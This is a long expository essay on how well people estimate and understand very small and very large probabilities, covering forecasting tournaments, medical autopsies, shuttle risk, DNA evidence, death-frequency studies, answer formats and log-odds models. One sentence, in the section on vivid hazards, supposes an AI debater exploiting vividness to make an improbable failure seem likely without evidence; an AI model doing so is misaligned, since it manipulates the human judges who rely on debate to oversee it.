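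The number of forecasts also overstates the strength of the evidence, because they concern only 380 questions. When something surprising happens, hundreds of people are wrong at once, so Friedman and colleagues sensibly treated the question as the unit of analysis. Many extreme forecasts were also easy because little time was left for anything to change. More than 109,000 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% came within two weeks of the question's closing date.

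A group can justifiably give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than its members do. Mellers and colleagues explain that the project combined individual forecasts on a scale based on odds, gave more weight to people with better records, and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1. This beat a simple average by as much as 60%. If several people have different evidence and all lean the same way, the group knows more than the average of their forecasts suggests. This reasoning fails if they all rely on the same evidence or make the same mistake.

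### Doctors and autopsies

Doctors are often sure of a diagnosis without ever learning whether it was right. As Mandel and Barnes point out, a doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to question the diagnosis. Autopsies test diagnoses more rigorously. Berner and Graber's 2008 review, *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, describes a study by Podbregar and colleagues of 126 patients who died in intensive care. Their doctors had recorded each diagnosis as completely certain, slightly uncertain or very uncertain. Autopsies showed that the doctors were wrong in 40% of the cases in which they had been completely certain, and about as often in the other two groups.

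An error rate of 40% would be far too high as an estimate for diagnoses in general, because patients whose doctors recognise a treatable illness are more likely to survive, and a study of deaths will miss many of these successes. Doctors may also be keener to request an autopsy when a case puzzles them. The percentages are also rough, since there were only 126 patients in three groups. But none of this readily explains why the doctors' certainty, which a colleague would have relied on, made so little difference.

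### The Space Shuttle

Engineers sometimes have to estimate risks too small for anyone to have learned from experience. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official accident report that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

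NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The engineers' figure of a 1 in 100 risk per flight gives about a 39% chance of two or more losses, while the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 gives about a one in a million chance. Feynman was writing after the first loss, so a fairer test uses only the 110 flights that followed, in which NASA lost one shuttle. For those flights, the engineers' figure gives 1.1 expected losses, and the managers' figure gives about a 1 in 900 chance of any loss.

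The managers were wrong by a factor of hundreds at least. The engineers' estimate is harder to judge, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with a risk of anything from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, and the risk must have changed as NASA modified the shuttle. This was also a single dispute, famous because it ended so badly, so it can't show how well engineers estimate small risks in general. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared experts' judgments of risk with the public's, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

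The managers' error would have been hard to notice from shuttle flights alone. Before Challenger, NASA had completed 24 shuttle missions without losing one. The chance of such a run was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The successes therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1, though they may have felt like proof. Other rockets provided better evidence. Feynman mentions a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that the shuttle had to be much more reliable because it carried people, but this requirement was not evidence that the shuttle met it.

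### A 2.3% forecast that came true

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also tested superforecasters. They and a group of specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity, but neither side changed the other's mind much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but the answers to 38 were known by 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

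The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

The olympiad result is only weak evidence that superforecasters' estimates of about 2% can't be trusted, because it is a single event. If superforecasters are perfectly calibrated, about one in every 43 things they consider 2.3% likely will happen. If such things really happen 10% of the time, the olympiad result was about four times as probable, so it should shift opinion somewhat towards that alternative. But a reader who had thought perfect calibration ten times as likely as the alternative should still favour perfect calibration by more than two to one. The similar answers from many superforecasters don't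 make the evidence stronger, because they were all forecasting the same event.

The olympiad forecast is also a selected example, since it is well known because it failed. A fair test would count every forecast near 2%. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is one reason that always predicting no change did as well as individual forecasters. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

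The other AI questions make it less likely that the olympiad result was just bad luck. On three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI systems achieved, while specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress on such tests. The experts' calibration had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

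Anyone who underestimates the pace of AI will get all of these forecasts wrong, so the misses are not separate tests of calibration. They are good evidence of a systematic error about AI progress, but much weaker evidence about the reliability of a 2% forecast on an election or a ceasefire. Another test is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

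### How far down the evidence goes

Superforecasters have the best record near zero and one. On questions about world events over the following weeks or months, their forecasts of a few percent are more accurate than a blanket 7%, though this record does not extend to questions about AI. The Canadian analysts' judgments of 10% and 90% were reliable, and even cautious, but their scale was too coarse to test more extreme judgments. Weather forecasts are reliable over much of the range, but a published 0% or 100% can be wrong several percent of the time. Ordinary tournament forecasters were already unreliable at 95%, and officials answering a survey were unreliable at much less extreme probabilities. The doctors' certainty gave their colleagues almost no information, at least among patients who died.

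There is hardly any evidence about how reliable these groups are below 1%, and no record yet shows that the events any group of professionals rates at one in a thousand happen about that often. Testing such a claim takes thousands of independent questions with trustworthy answers. The Good Judgment Project's 888,328 forecasts concerned only 380 questions, and The Weather Channel's forecasts covered far more occasions but came in steps too coarse to express a probability that small. Such small probabilities may also depend on how someone asks for them, as the tournament's organisers found when they surveyed the public in two answer formats. The Shuttle estimates show that experienced people can be wrong by a factor of hundreds in this range without noticing.

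## Telling one in a thousand from one in a million

NASA's managers had to estimate a very small probability themselves. A passenger who is told that a flight carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster has the easier task of understanding how much smaller that risk is than 1 in 1,000. A person could be good at understanding small probabilities but bad at estimating them, and an answer format that helps with one task may not help with the other.

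### Understanding a small probability

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when told how likely a plant was to have a serious accident. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that people were willing to pay the same insurance premium, on average, against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. They also offered similar premiums against risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

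The result for the larger risks is harder to excuse. For a loss of $100,000, a premium that exactly covers the expected loss is about $154 at a risk of 1 in 650 and about $1.47 at 1 in 68,000. For the smaller risks, the premium is $1 at 1 in 100,000 and one cent at 1 in 10,000,000, a difference few people would bother with.

Each person in these experiments considered only one risk. Someone who sees "1 in 68,000" alone has nothing to compare it with and may just think of it as small. As Sunstein says, most educated people would know that 1 in 100,000 is worse than 1 in 1,000,000 if they saw both. But people who can rank risks correctly may still not respond to the size of the difference. In one survey Sunstein describes, the same people saw several risks of death, and over 40% would pay no more for a much larger reduction in risk. In another, people would pay only 20% more to lower their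 risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although standard economic theory predicts they would pay about three times as much.

Some people seem to treat a risk as either real or absent. In insurance experiments by McClelland and colleagues, people paid little or nothing to cover risks below a certain threshold, and far more than the expected loss above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt if the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Over two trips a day for 55 years, or about 40,000 trips, that adds up to a 1% chance of being killed.

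People may offer equal payments for different risks because they doubt the stated numbers, even if they can tell them apart. Suppose a woman living near a chemical plant thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's safety analysis is badly wrong, in which case the real risk is 1 in 100. That possibility alone gives her a risk of 1 in 100,000. She would then consider a plant with an official risk of 1 in 100,000 only about twice as dangerous as one with an official risk of 1 in 10,000,000, so it would be foolish for her to pay a hundred times as much for insurance. The payments in the surveys were also hypothetical. Sunstein expects real markets to be more sensitive to small differences in risk, since some buyers will notice them and affect the price.

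Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, including comparison scenarios along the probability scale. One of their comparisons was the risk of dying in a car accident. People can compare an unfamiliar number with a familiar risk like this, but the researcher's choice of comparison can also influence their answers.

Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002), in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, tested understanding more directly, using pictures instead of payments. They showed students a proportion between 0.0001 and 0.01, either as a decimal or as "1 in X", and then asked them to turn that proportion of 50,000 black dots on a screen white. For 1 in 1,000, the correct number is 50. The average curves for the two groups imply about 86 white dots for students who saw the decimal and 79 for students who saw "1 in 1,000". A third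 group, who saw a screen with 50 white dots and tried to reproduce it, would have made about 74. Much of the overshoot therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the dot task, and people's grasp of the numbers was fairly good on average, at least down to 1 in 10,000, though individuals varied a lot.

Cohen and colleagues excluded four students who made fewer white dots when the proportion was higher. Misreading the "1 in X" format, in which a bigger X means a smaller probability, would lead someone to do this. A reader who judges by the size of X will think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500, although it is about 29% less likely. The mistake is harder to make when both risks have the same denominator, as in 14 and 20 in 10,000. The four students may have reversed the task for some other reason, but anyone who asks for answers as "1 in X" should check for reversals.

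### DNA matches

Jurors who hear DNA evidence have to understand very small probabilities. The random match probability is the chance that a person unrelated to whoever left a sample would match it. Suppose that one of a city's million residents left a bloodstain, that a resident's DNA matches it, and that there is no other evidence against anyone.

| Random match probability | Other residents expected to match | Chance that the matching resident left the stain |
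|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 0.001 | About 99.9% |

A juror who hears all three figures as "practically impossible" will treat a nearly worthless case, an even bet and a very strong case the same way. A juror may also mistake a 1 in 1,000 chance of a coincidental match for a 99.9% chance that the suspect left the stain. In this example the correct figure is 0.1%, because the match leaves about a thousand other people under equal suspicion.

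The table assumes that the laboratory never makes a mistake. If it mixes up samples and reports a false match once in 1,000 tests of innocent people, the overall chance of a false match is about 1 in 1,000, whether the chance of a coincidental match is one in a million or one in a billion. A juror who gives those two figures equal weight may be sensibly allowing for laboratory error. Researchers who vary the match probability in a mock trial therefore can't conclude that jurors are insensitive to small numbers unless they also tell the jurors how often the laboratory is wrong.

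Counting the residents who would match makes the problem easier because it turns a probability into a frequency. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, who found that people combine evidence more accurately when they receive it as frequencies. In the dot task, however, students were more accurate overall with decimals than with "1 in X". The results are compatible because combining evidence and sensing a number's size are different tasks.

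### Estimating how often people die of rare causes

In the early 1970s, about one American in a thousand died of a stroke each year and about one in a million died in a flood. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, which was likelier and by how much. About 90% of each group correctly chose stroke. The true ratio was 1,020 to 1, but the average answer was 43 to 1 among the students and 186 to 1 among the League members. (These are geometric means, which suit ratios because one enormous answer doesn't dominate them.)

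The participants judged 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, with true ratios from 1.25 to 1 up to about 100,000 to 1. They could write any number, and the answer sheet had a scale marked in powers of ten up to a million. They usually chose the more common cause when it was at least twice as common, but they were poor at judging how much more common it was. Among League members, judged ratios rose only about fivefold for each tenfold increase in the true ratio. Large ratios were not always underestimated, though. The students thought cancer killed about 1,500 times as many people as cold weather, when the true figure was 982.

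Another group of students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. As a starting point, Lichtenstein and colleagues told some of them that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, told of 50,000 road deaths | Average estimate, told of 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
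| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The students generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Strokes killed a thousand times as many people as floods, but only about 12 times as many by one group's estimates and 8 times as many by the other's.

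The starting figure affected the point at which students went from overestimating deaths to underestimating them. Students told the number of road deaths tended to overestimate any cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year, a risk of roughly 1 in 250,000. For those told the number of electrocutions, the turning point was less clear but came at around 250 deaths a year, or 1 in 800,000. The larger starting figure raised the estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, typically to about double. Random error in people's estimates could also produce some of the shift from overestimation to underestimation, so the shift doesn't show that people have special difficulty with rare events.

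A general inability to use large numbers can't explain these errors either. When other students compared how often English words appear in print, their judged ratios were about twice the true ones but rose in proportion to them, up to 6,126 to 1 for "the" and "cork". Students who compared occupations underestimated only ratios of around 1,000 to 1. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, people see words all day but rarely encounter deaths, and the deaths they do see are a biased sample.

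News reports contribute to that bias. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that people's estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, even after allowing for the actual death rates. They add that people's views may also influence the news, since newspapers cover what readers already consider important. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained these biases and asked participants to avoid them, but the participants could not correct their answers.

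Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, because people then find it easier to imagine. An AI debater could exploit this by describing an improbable failure in vivid detail without offering evidence that it is likely.

### Adding up the ways something could fail

Engineers often have no record of the failure they are worried about, so they use a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. They estimate the probability of each cause and combine them. They can then estimate probabilities far smaller than anyone could judge directly, but only if the diagram includes all the important causes.

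Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment on whether people notice missing causes. Students looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Based on the first group's answers, they should have assigned 46.8% to other problems, but they assigned only about twice the first group's 7.8%. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

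People who overlook some causes of a failure underestimate its probability, whereas the students in the death study overestimated how common rare causes of death were. The direction of the error therefore depends on how a person arrives at the number, so nobody can correct small probabilities by raising or lowering them all. According to the same paper, about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, and engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams.

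### Two estimates of human extinction

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X" for the chance of extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

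The first estimate, 5%, is 750,000 times as large as the second, 1 in 15 million. In log-odds they differ by 13.6, almost as much as an even chance differs from one in a million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a ratio of 600,000.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. The format may have had a large effect by itself. People mostly see percentages attached to fairly likely events, such as rain or an election win, and 1 in 15 million written as a percentage is 0.0000067%. The "one in X" format encourages large numbers and may remind people of lotteries. But the examples may also have led people to compare extinction with being struck by lightning or becoming president, and the median answer was close to the figure for becoming president.

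Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly dividing people into four groups, using either percentages or "1 in X", with or without the examples. They could also vary the examples, since a list that stops at 1 in 100 may lead to very different answers from one that includes 1 in 10,000,000. In the death estimates, where the format stayed the same, a fiftyfold difference in the reference figure changed a typical estimate by a factor of only about two. The effect may be larger for human extinction, because people have some idea how many of their neighbours die of strokes but no comparable knowledge on which to base an estimate of extinction.

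Many respondents may have had no number in mind until someone asked for one, so neither 1 in 15 million nor 5% should be treated as the public's real opinion. Perhaps they believed only that extinction was possible but unlikely, which is compatible with both answers. The follow-up covered only the public, so it doesn't show how the same changes would have affected the tournament's superforecasters, whose median was 1%, or its specialists, whose median was 6%. People who already have a considered estimate, or who often use small probabilities, may be harder to influence.

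### Decimals and "1 in X" when the truth is known

Nobody can check an extinction estimate, but Cohen and colleagues ran another experiment in which they knew the right answers. They showed 80 students a mixture of black and white dots for two seconds and asked them to estimate the proportion that were white. Some students answered with a decimal and others with "1 in X". The next table shows what the average curves for the two groups imply.

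| Actual proportion | Estimate given as a decimal | Estimate given as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 2,400 | About 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 160 | About 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 11 | About 1 in 46 |

Both groups overestimated, by a factor of five or six at 1 in 1,000. The error was much smaller in the reverse task, where students who saw the number 1 in 1,000 made screens with less than twice the right proportion of white dots. This suggests that people are better at understanding a small number than at producing one.

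Both groups saw the same kinds of screens, so the difference between the columns must come from the answer format. Neither format was more accurate throughout. Students who used decimals made their largest errors near 1 in 100, while those who used "1 in X" made theirs near 1 in 10,000. The "1 in X" format also compressed a hundredfold range of proportions to an eighteenfold one, while decimals stretched it to more than two hundredfold.

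The figures for 1 in 10,000 are the least certain, since fewer than a tenth of the screens had proportions below 1 in 1,000. Estimating dots at a glance is also very different from judging whether an argument is sound. Still, the experiment shows that one format can give smaller answers than another without being more accurate. If "1 in X" affected answers about extinction as it affected estimates of the smallest proportions of dots, it would have raised the public's estimates, and something else about the follow-up, perhaps the examples, must have lowered them. But the dot experiment stops at 1 in 10,000, and people could see what they were estimating, so it can't settle the matter.

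### Scales and magnifiers

Surveys usually ask people to type a percentage. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared typing with two visual scales in a survey of 5,366 Dutch adults. Participants answered 18 questions about health risks, such as dying within ten years or catching flu. One group typed a number from 0 to 100. Another clicked on a line marked from 0% to 100%. A third clicked on the same line, then could adjust their answer using a magnified view of the area within half a percentage point of their click.

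When people type in a probability, their answers cluster at 0%, 50% and 100%. Earlier research found that many people who say 50% mean that they have no idea. An answer of 0% is just as ambiguous, because the person might mean one in 300 or one in a billion.

| Answer format | Answers of 0%, 50% or 100%, as recorded | After rounding to the nearest whole percent |
|---|---|---|
| Typed percentage | 31% | 32% |
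| Marked line | 5% | 15% |
| Marked line with magnifier | 5% | 20% |

The figures as recorded exaggerate the benefit of the visual scales. Both scales recorded two decimal places, so a person who aimed for 50% and clicked slightly to one side might get 50.13%. Even after rounding, the scales substantially reduced answers of 0%, 50% and 100%. The plain line reduced them by 9, 4 and 4 percentage points respectively, and the magnifier by 4, 5 and 2 points. People who were less comfortable with numbers benefited most.

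Fewer answers of exactly 0% would not be an improvement if people were clicking at random near the end of the line. To check this, Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared the answers with facts about the respondents. For example, people who gave themselves a higher chance of dying should tend to be older and sicker, and beliefs about flu should go with decisions about flu shots, which the researchers asked about again four months later. All three formats passed these tests. Most of the correlations did not differ between formats, and where they did, the visual scales did slightly better. Respondents rated the survey with the plain line more highly than the one with the magnifier, and the researchers recommend the plain line.

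These correlations are good evidence that the scales did not simply add noise, but they are not evidence of calibration, because they would be exactly the same if everyone's estimate were ten times too high. They also can't show whether people distinguish between very small probabilities. Rounding every answer to a whole percent removed any difference between 0.4% and 0.01%, yet the correlations did not change. The scales recorded only two decimal places, so the smallest answer above zero was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, and nobody could have used them to answer one in a million.

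An earlier magnifier enlarged only the range from 0% to 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman mention a criticism that this encourages low answers by making that part of the scale more prominent. A two-step version avoids this by showing the enlarged range only to people who have already chosen an answer between 0% and 1%. In a 2011 study by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, the two-step version reduced the number of 0% answers and improved predictions of people's attitudes and reported behaviour. This suggests that people hold beliefs about probabilities below 1% that an ordinary scale doesn't record, though not that those beliefs are accurate.

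### Choosing a format for extreme answers

Typed percentages are a poor way to express probabilities below 1%, because people rarely use decimals. On the Dutch survey's first question, about the next day's weather, only two of the roughly 1,800 people who typed their answers used a decimal. Someone who believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 but answers in whole percents must put either 0%, which denies the risk, or 1%, which is ten times too high.

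People can easily write one in a million as odds or as "1 in X". For near-certainties, "1 in X" works only if people are asked for their chance of being wrong, so that someone who is 99.9% sure answers "1 in 1,000". Odds can express either end of the scale, but the highest odds that people gave in the 1977 experiments on certainty were far too high. A marked scale can cover the same range if its steps are powers of ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues printed such a scale at the top of their answer sheets, but the people who used it still thought strokes were much closer in frequency to floods than they were.

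If a human judge in an AI debate answered in odds or on a finer scale instead of in whole percents, the judge could at least distinguish 99.5% from 99.999%. But being able to record a probability of one in a million doesn't mean people know enough to estimate it, and the 99.999% answer might be no more reliable than the 99.5% one.

To find out which format makes forecasts of rare events most accurate, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to different formats and compare their answers with what happened. The tournament's organisers listed five topics for future research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, including finding and validating better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts.

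## How random error and compression distort the ends of the scale

People tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, as students did when they estimated deaths from botulism. People also underestimate the chance that their own answers are wrong, even when they put the odds of being right at a million to one. Both errors can appear in the same answers from one person if those answers contain some random error, even though the two errors seem to call for opposite corrections.

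### One set of forecasts, grouped in two ways

Suppose a forecaster judges the chance of rain correctly every day but reports it carelessly. The actual chance is 10% on 100 days, 50% on another 100 and 90% on another 100. The forecaster reports the right figure 80% of the time and each of the two wrong figures 10% of the time.

| Actual chance of rain | Days reported as 10% | Days reported as 50% | Days reported as 90% | Average report |
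|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 22% |
| 50% | 10 | 80 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 80 | 78% |
| Share of days with rain | 22% | 50% | 78% | |

Careless errors make the forecaster seem both to overestimate unlikely rain and to be too sure of dry weather, though the forecaster's beliefs have neither bias. On days when the chance of rain was 10%, the average report was 22%. On days when the forecaster reported 10%, it rained 22% of the time, because those days included some with a higher chance of rain that the forecaster carelessly reported as 10%, and none with a lower chance to balance them.

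*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) uses random error to reconcile two bodies of research with opposite findings. In studies of how people revise their opinions, researchers can calculate the correct probability, for example from the contents of a bag and the chips drawn from it. They average people's estimates at each correct probability and generally find underconfidence. In calibration studies, researchers don't know the correct probability for a single quiz answer, so they group answers by stated probability and usually find overconfidence. The paper shows that adding random error to perfectly calibrated judgments can produce both patterns.

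Someone who relies on another person's probability knows only what that person said, so what matters to them is the grouping by stated probability, which is the grouping that shows overconfidence.

### Errors that can go only one way

A person who is rightly certain can't report more than 100%, so any error in the report must lower it. Someone who is 90% sure can err in either direction. Some people who report 100% should therefore have reported less, and no errors in the other direction offset theirs.

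Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how large the random error in stated probabilities might be. They modelled each stated probability as the person's belief plus a normally distributed error, and counted anything above 100% as 100%. The error that best fitted almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points (a variance of 0.02). An error that large turns about a quarter of 90% beliefs, and 8% of 80% beliefs, into reports of 100%. If beliefs were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, about 9% of the answers reported as certain would be wrong.

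That 9% is only a rough guide. People simply know the answers to many quiz questions, which would lower it. The estimate of random error is also partly circular, because Juslin and colleagues assumed that the underlying beliefs were calibrated and then chose the amount of error that best reproduced the observed results. If people lean towards certainty, the estimate would include some of that bias. Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test, and Graham's repeated surveys suggest that only part of the error behind false certainty is random.

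### A few slips among reliable answers

Suppose a judge calls 10,000 answers certain. Of these, 9,000 are careful answers that are right 99.9% of the time, so they contain 9 errors. The other 1,000 are slips, such as a misread question or a guess that felt like a memory. These are right only 60% of the time, so they contain 400 errors. Overall, the judge is right about 96% of the time, and slips cause about 98% of the errors.

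Making the careful answers more reliable would barely improve the judge's overall accuracy. Even if they were 99.9999% reliable, the judge would still be right only 96% of the time. If they were 99.99% reliable, the judge would have to slip less than once in about 440 answers to be right 99.9% of the time overall.

Slips could also explain why accuracy rises so slowly at very high odds. Once careful answers are rarely wrong, most errors come from slips, and people who don't notice a slip have no reason to lower their odds. But slips would have to be very common to explain the 1977 results by themselves. If slips are right 60% of the time, a quarter of the answers given at a million to one would have to be slips to produce the 10% error rate. That is far too many to blame on misread questions, though it is more plausible if most of the slips were inferences that people mistook for memories.

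### The linear log-odds model

Random error scatters people's reports, whereas compression moves them in a regular way. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, described the pattern as a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(stated) = γ × log-odds(true) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

The slope, γ (gamma), is the share of a difference in true log-odds that remains in the stated log-odds. The other number, p₀, is the probability at which the stated and true values agree. If γ is 1, every report is accurate. If γ is below 1, reports move towards p₀, so people overestimate probabilities below it and underestimate those above it.

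If γ = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.5, the last term is zero, because an even chance has log-odds of zero, and the formula halves the true log-odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 has log-odds of −6.91, and half of that, −3.45, converts back to about 3%. A chance of 1 in 1,000,000 has log-odds of −13.82, and half of that converts back to about 0.1%. The second probability is a thousand times smaller than the first, but the person reports it as only about thirty times smaller.

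| True probability | Stated if γ = 0.8 | Stated if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

Changing p₀ affects the comparison less. In studies of gambles, p₀ is usually near 0.37. With γ still at 0.5, that value would lower the two reports to 2.4% and 0.08%, and the first would still be about thirty times the second.

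Measured values of the slope γ vary widely. For small probabilities, γ is roughly the logarithm of the judged ratio divided by the logarithm of the true ratio. The students' estimates of deaths from strokes and floods imply a γ of about 0.3 or 0.36, depending on which starting figure they heard. In the dot experiment by Cohen and colleagues, γ was about 0.63 for answers in the form "1 in X" and about 1.2 for decimals. The Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts matched events best after Mandel and Barnes multiplied the forecasts' log-odds by 2.2, which would correct for a γ of about 0.45.

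The slope can also vary within one person. Zhang and Maloney found slopes both above and below 1 in the same participants, depending on the condition, even when trials from the different conditions came in random order. A correction estimated from one task may therefore be wrong for another.

If the slope were known and stable, compression would be easy to reverse by applying the formula backwards, but this would also magnify random error. If γ is 0.5, a report of 0.1% converts back to one in a million. If the person carelessly writes 0.2% instead, that converts to 1 in 250,000, so a twofold error becomes a fourfold one.

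A slope above 1 is a simple way to describe real overconfidence. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) uses the same formula for people's ratings of their own answers and allows the slope, γ, to be above or below 1. A person who is right 90% of the time and has a γ of 2 would claim to be 98.8% sure. Random error can make a calibrated person look overconfident in the same way, so researchers can't read the slope directly off a calibration curve.

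### Limited mental precision

*The bounded rationality of probability distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2020) proposes that limited mental precision causes the compression described by the straight line. Suppose the mind stores a probability as a position on a short ruler and reads it back with some random error. If the ruler covers a wide range of log-odds, neighbouring probabilities lie so close together that people confuse them. If it covers a narrow range, people can tell those probabilities apart, but everything outside the range is placed at the nearer end of the ruler. In this bounded log-odds model, people also allow for their uncertainty by moving less reliable readings towards an anchor.

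In a test of the model, 75 participants chose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and judged what share of the dots on a screen were black or white. Both tasks used eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. The model predicted the answers better than eleven alternatives that each changed at least one of its assumptions. The ruler covered only about 16% to 80% for the dots and 35% to 85% for the gambles. On such a ruler, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 would occupy the same position, and only the small allowance for uncertainty would separate them. That loses much more of the difference than shrinking it from thousandfold to thirtyfold.

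Such a narrow range can still be a sensible compromise. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much information about the true probabilities a typical participant's answers could carry. The ranges participants used came within 3% of the maximum, while a range of 1% to 99% would have fallen 12% to 17% short of it.

The range can also change with the task. Maloney, quoted by Medical Xpress (2020), compares the brain to a microscope with variable magnification, able to represent a wide range of probabilities roughly or a narrow range in detail. He suggests that people might zoom in on very small probabilities when thinking about causes of death. In twelve earlier studies of gambles, people tended to have steeper slopes when the probabilities covered a narrower range (rank correlation −0.56). If this pattern holds for tiny risks, a judge who considers only those would tell them apart better than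 one who also considers even chances. But twelve studies are weak evidence, and the team's own experiment went no lower than 1%, so this remains a prediction for probabilities near one in a million.

Later research supports the general idea but disputes the details. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (2021) develops the model's account of uncertainty, in which people rely more on a prior estimate when they are less sure of what they have seen, which flattens the slope. Bedi's *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (2025) uses neither log-odds nor a fixed anchor. It proposes that people know a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so when their impression of it is noisy, their best estimate lies further from the boundary. Adding an artificial boundary at 0.5 produced a second set of distortions around it and changed how people valued gambles by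 about 15%. People's answers also varied less near boundaries, which the earlier models don't explain.

All these accounts concern probabilities that people can see or read. They help explain why readers hardly distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, but we can't infer from them how often people are wrong about their own answers.

### Misleading questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, explain how misleading questions could make people look overconfident. Someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to remember the populations. If that works, the person is 100% confident. Otherwise the person looks for a cue, such as whether one city has a football team in the top division. Among large West German cities at the time, a city with such a team was bigger than one without in 91% of pairs, so 91% confidence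 based on that cue would have been about right. But quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, and nearly everyone wrongly chooses New York. On questions like that, confidence that experience justifies will be too high.

Gigerenzer and his co-authors gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The 300 pairs came from 25 cities drawn at random, so nobody could have picked them for being tricky. The students' average confidence was 13.8 percentage points too high on the general-knowledge questions and 0.9 points too low on the city questions.

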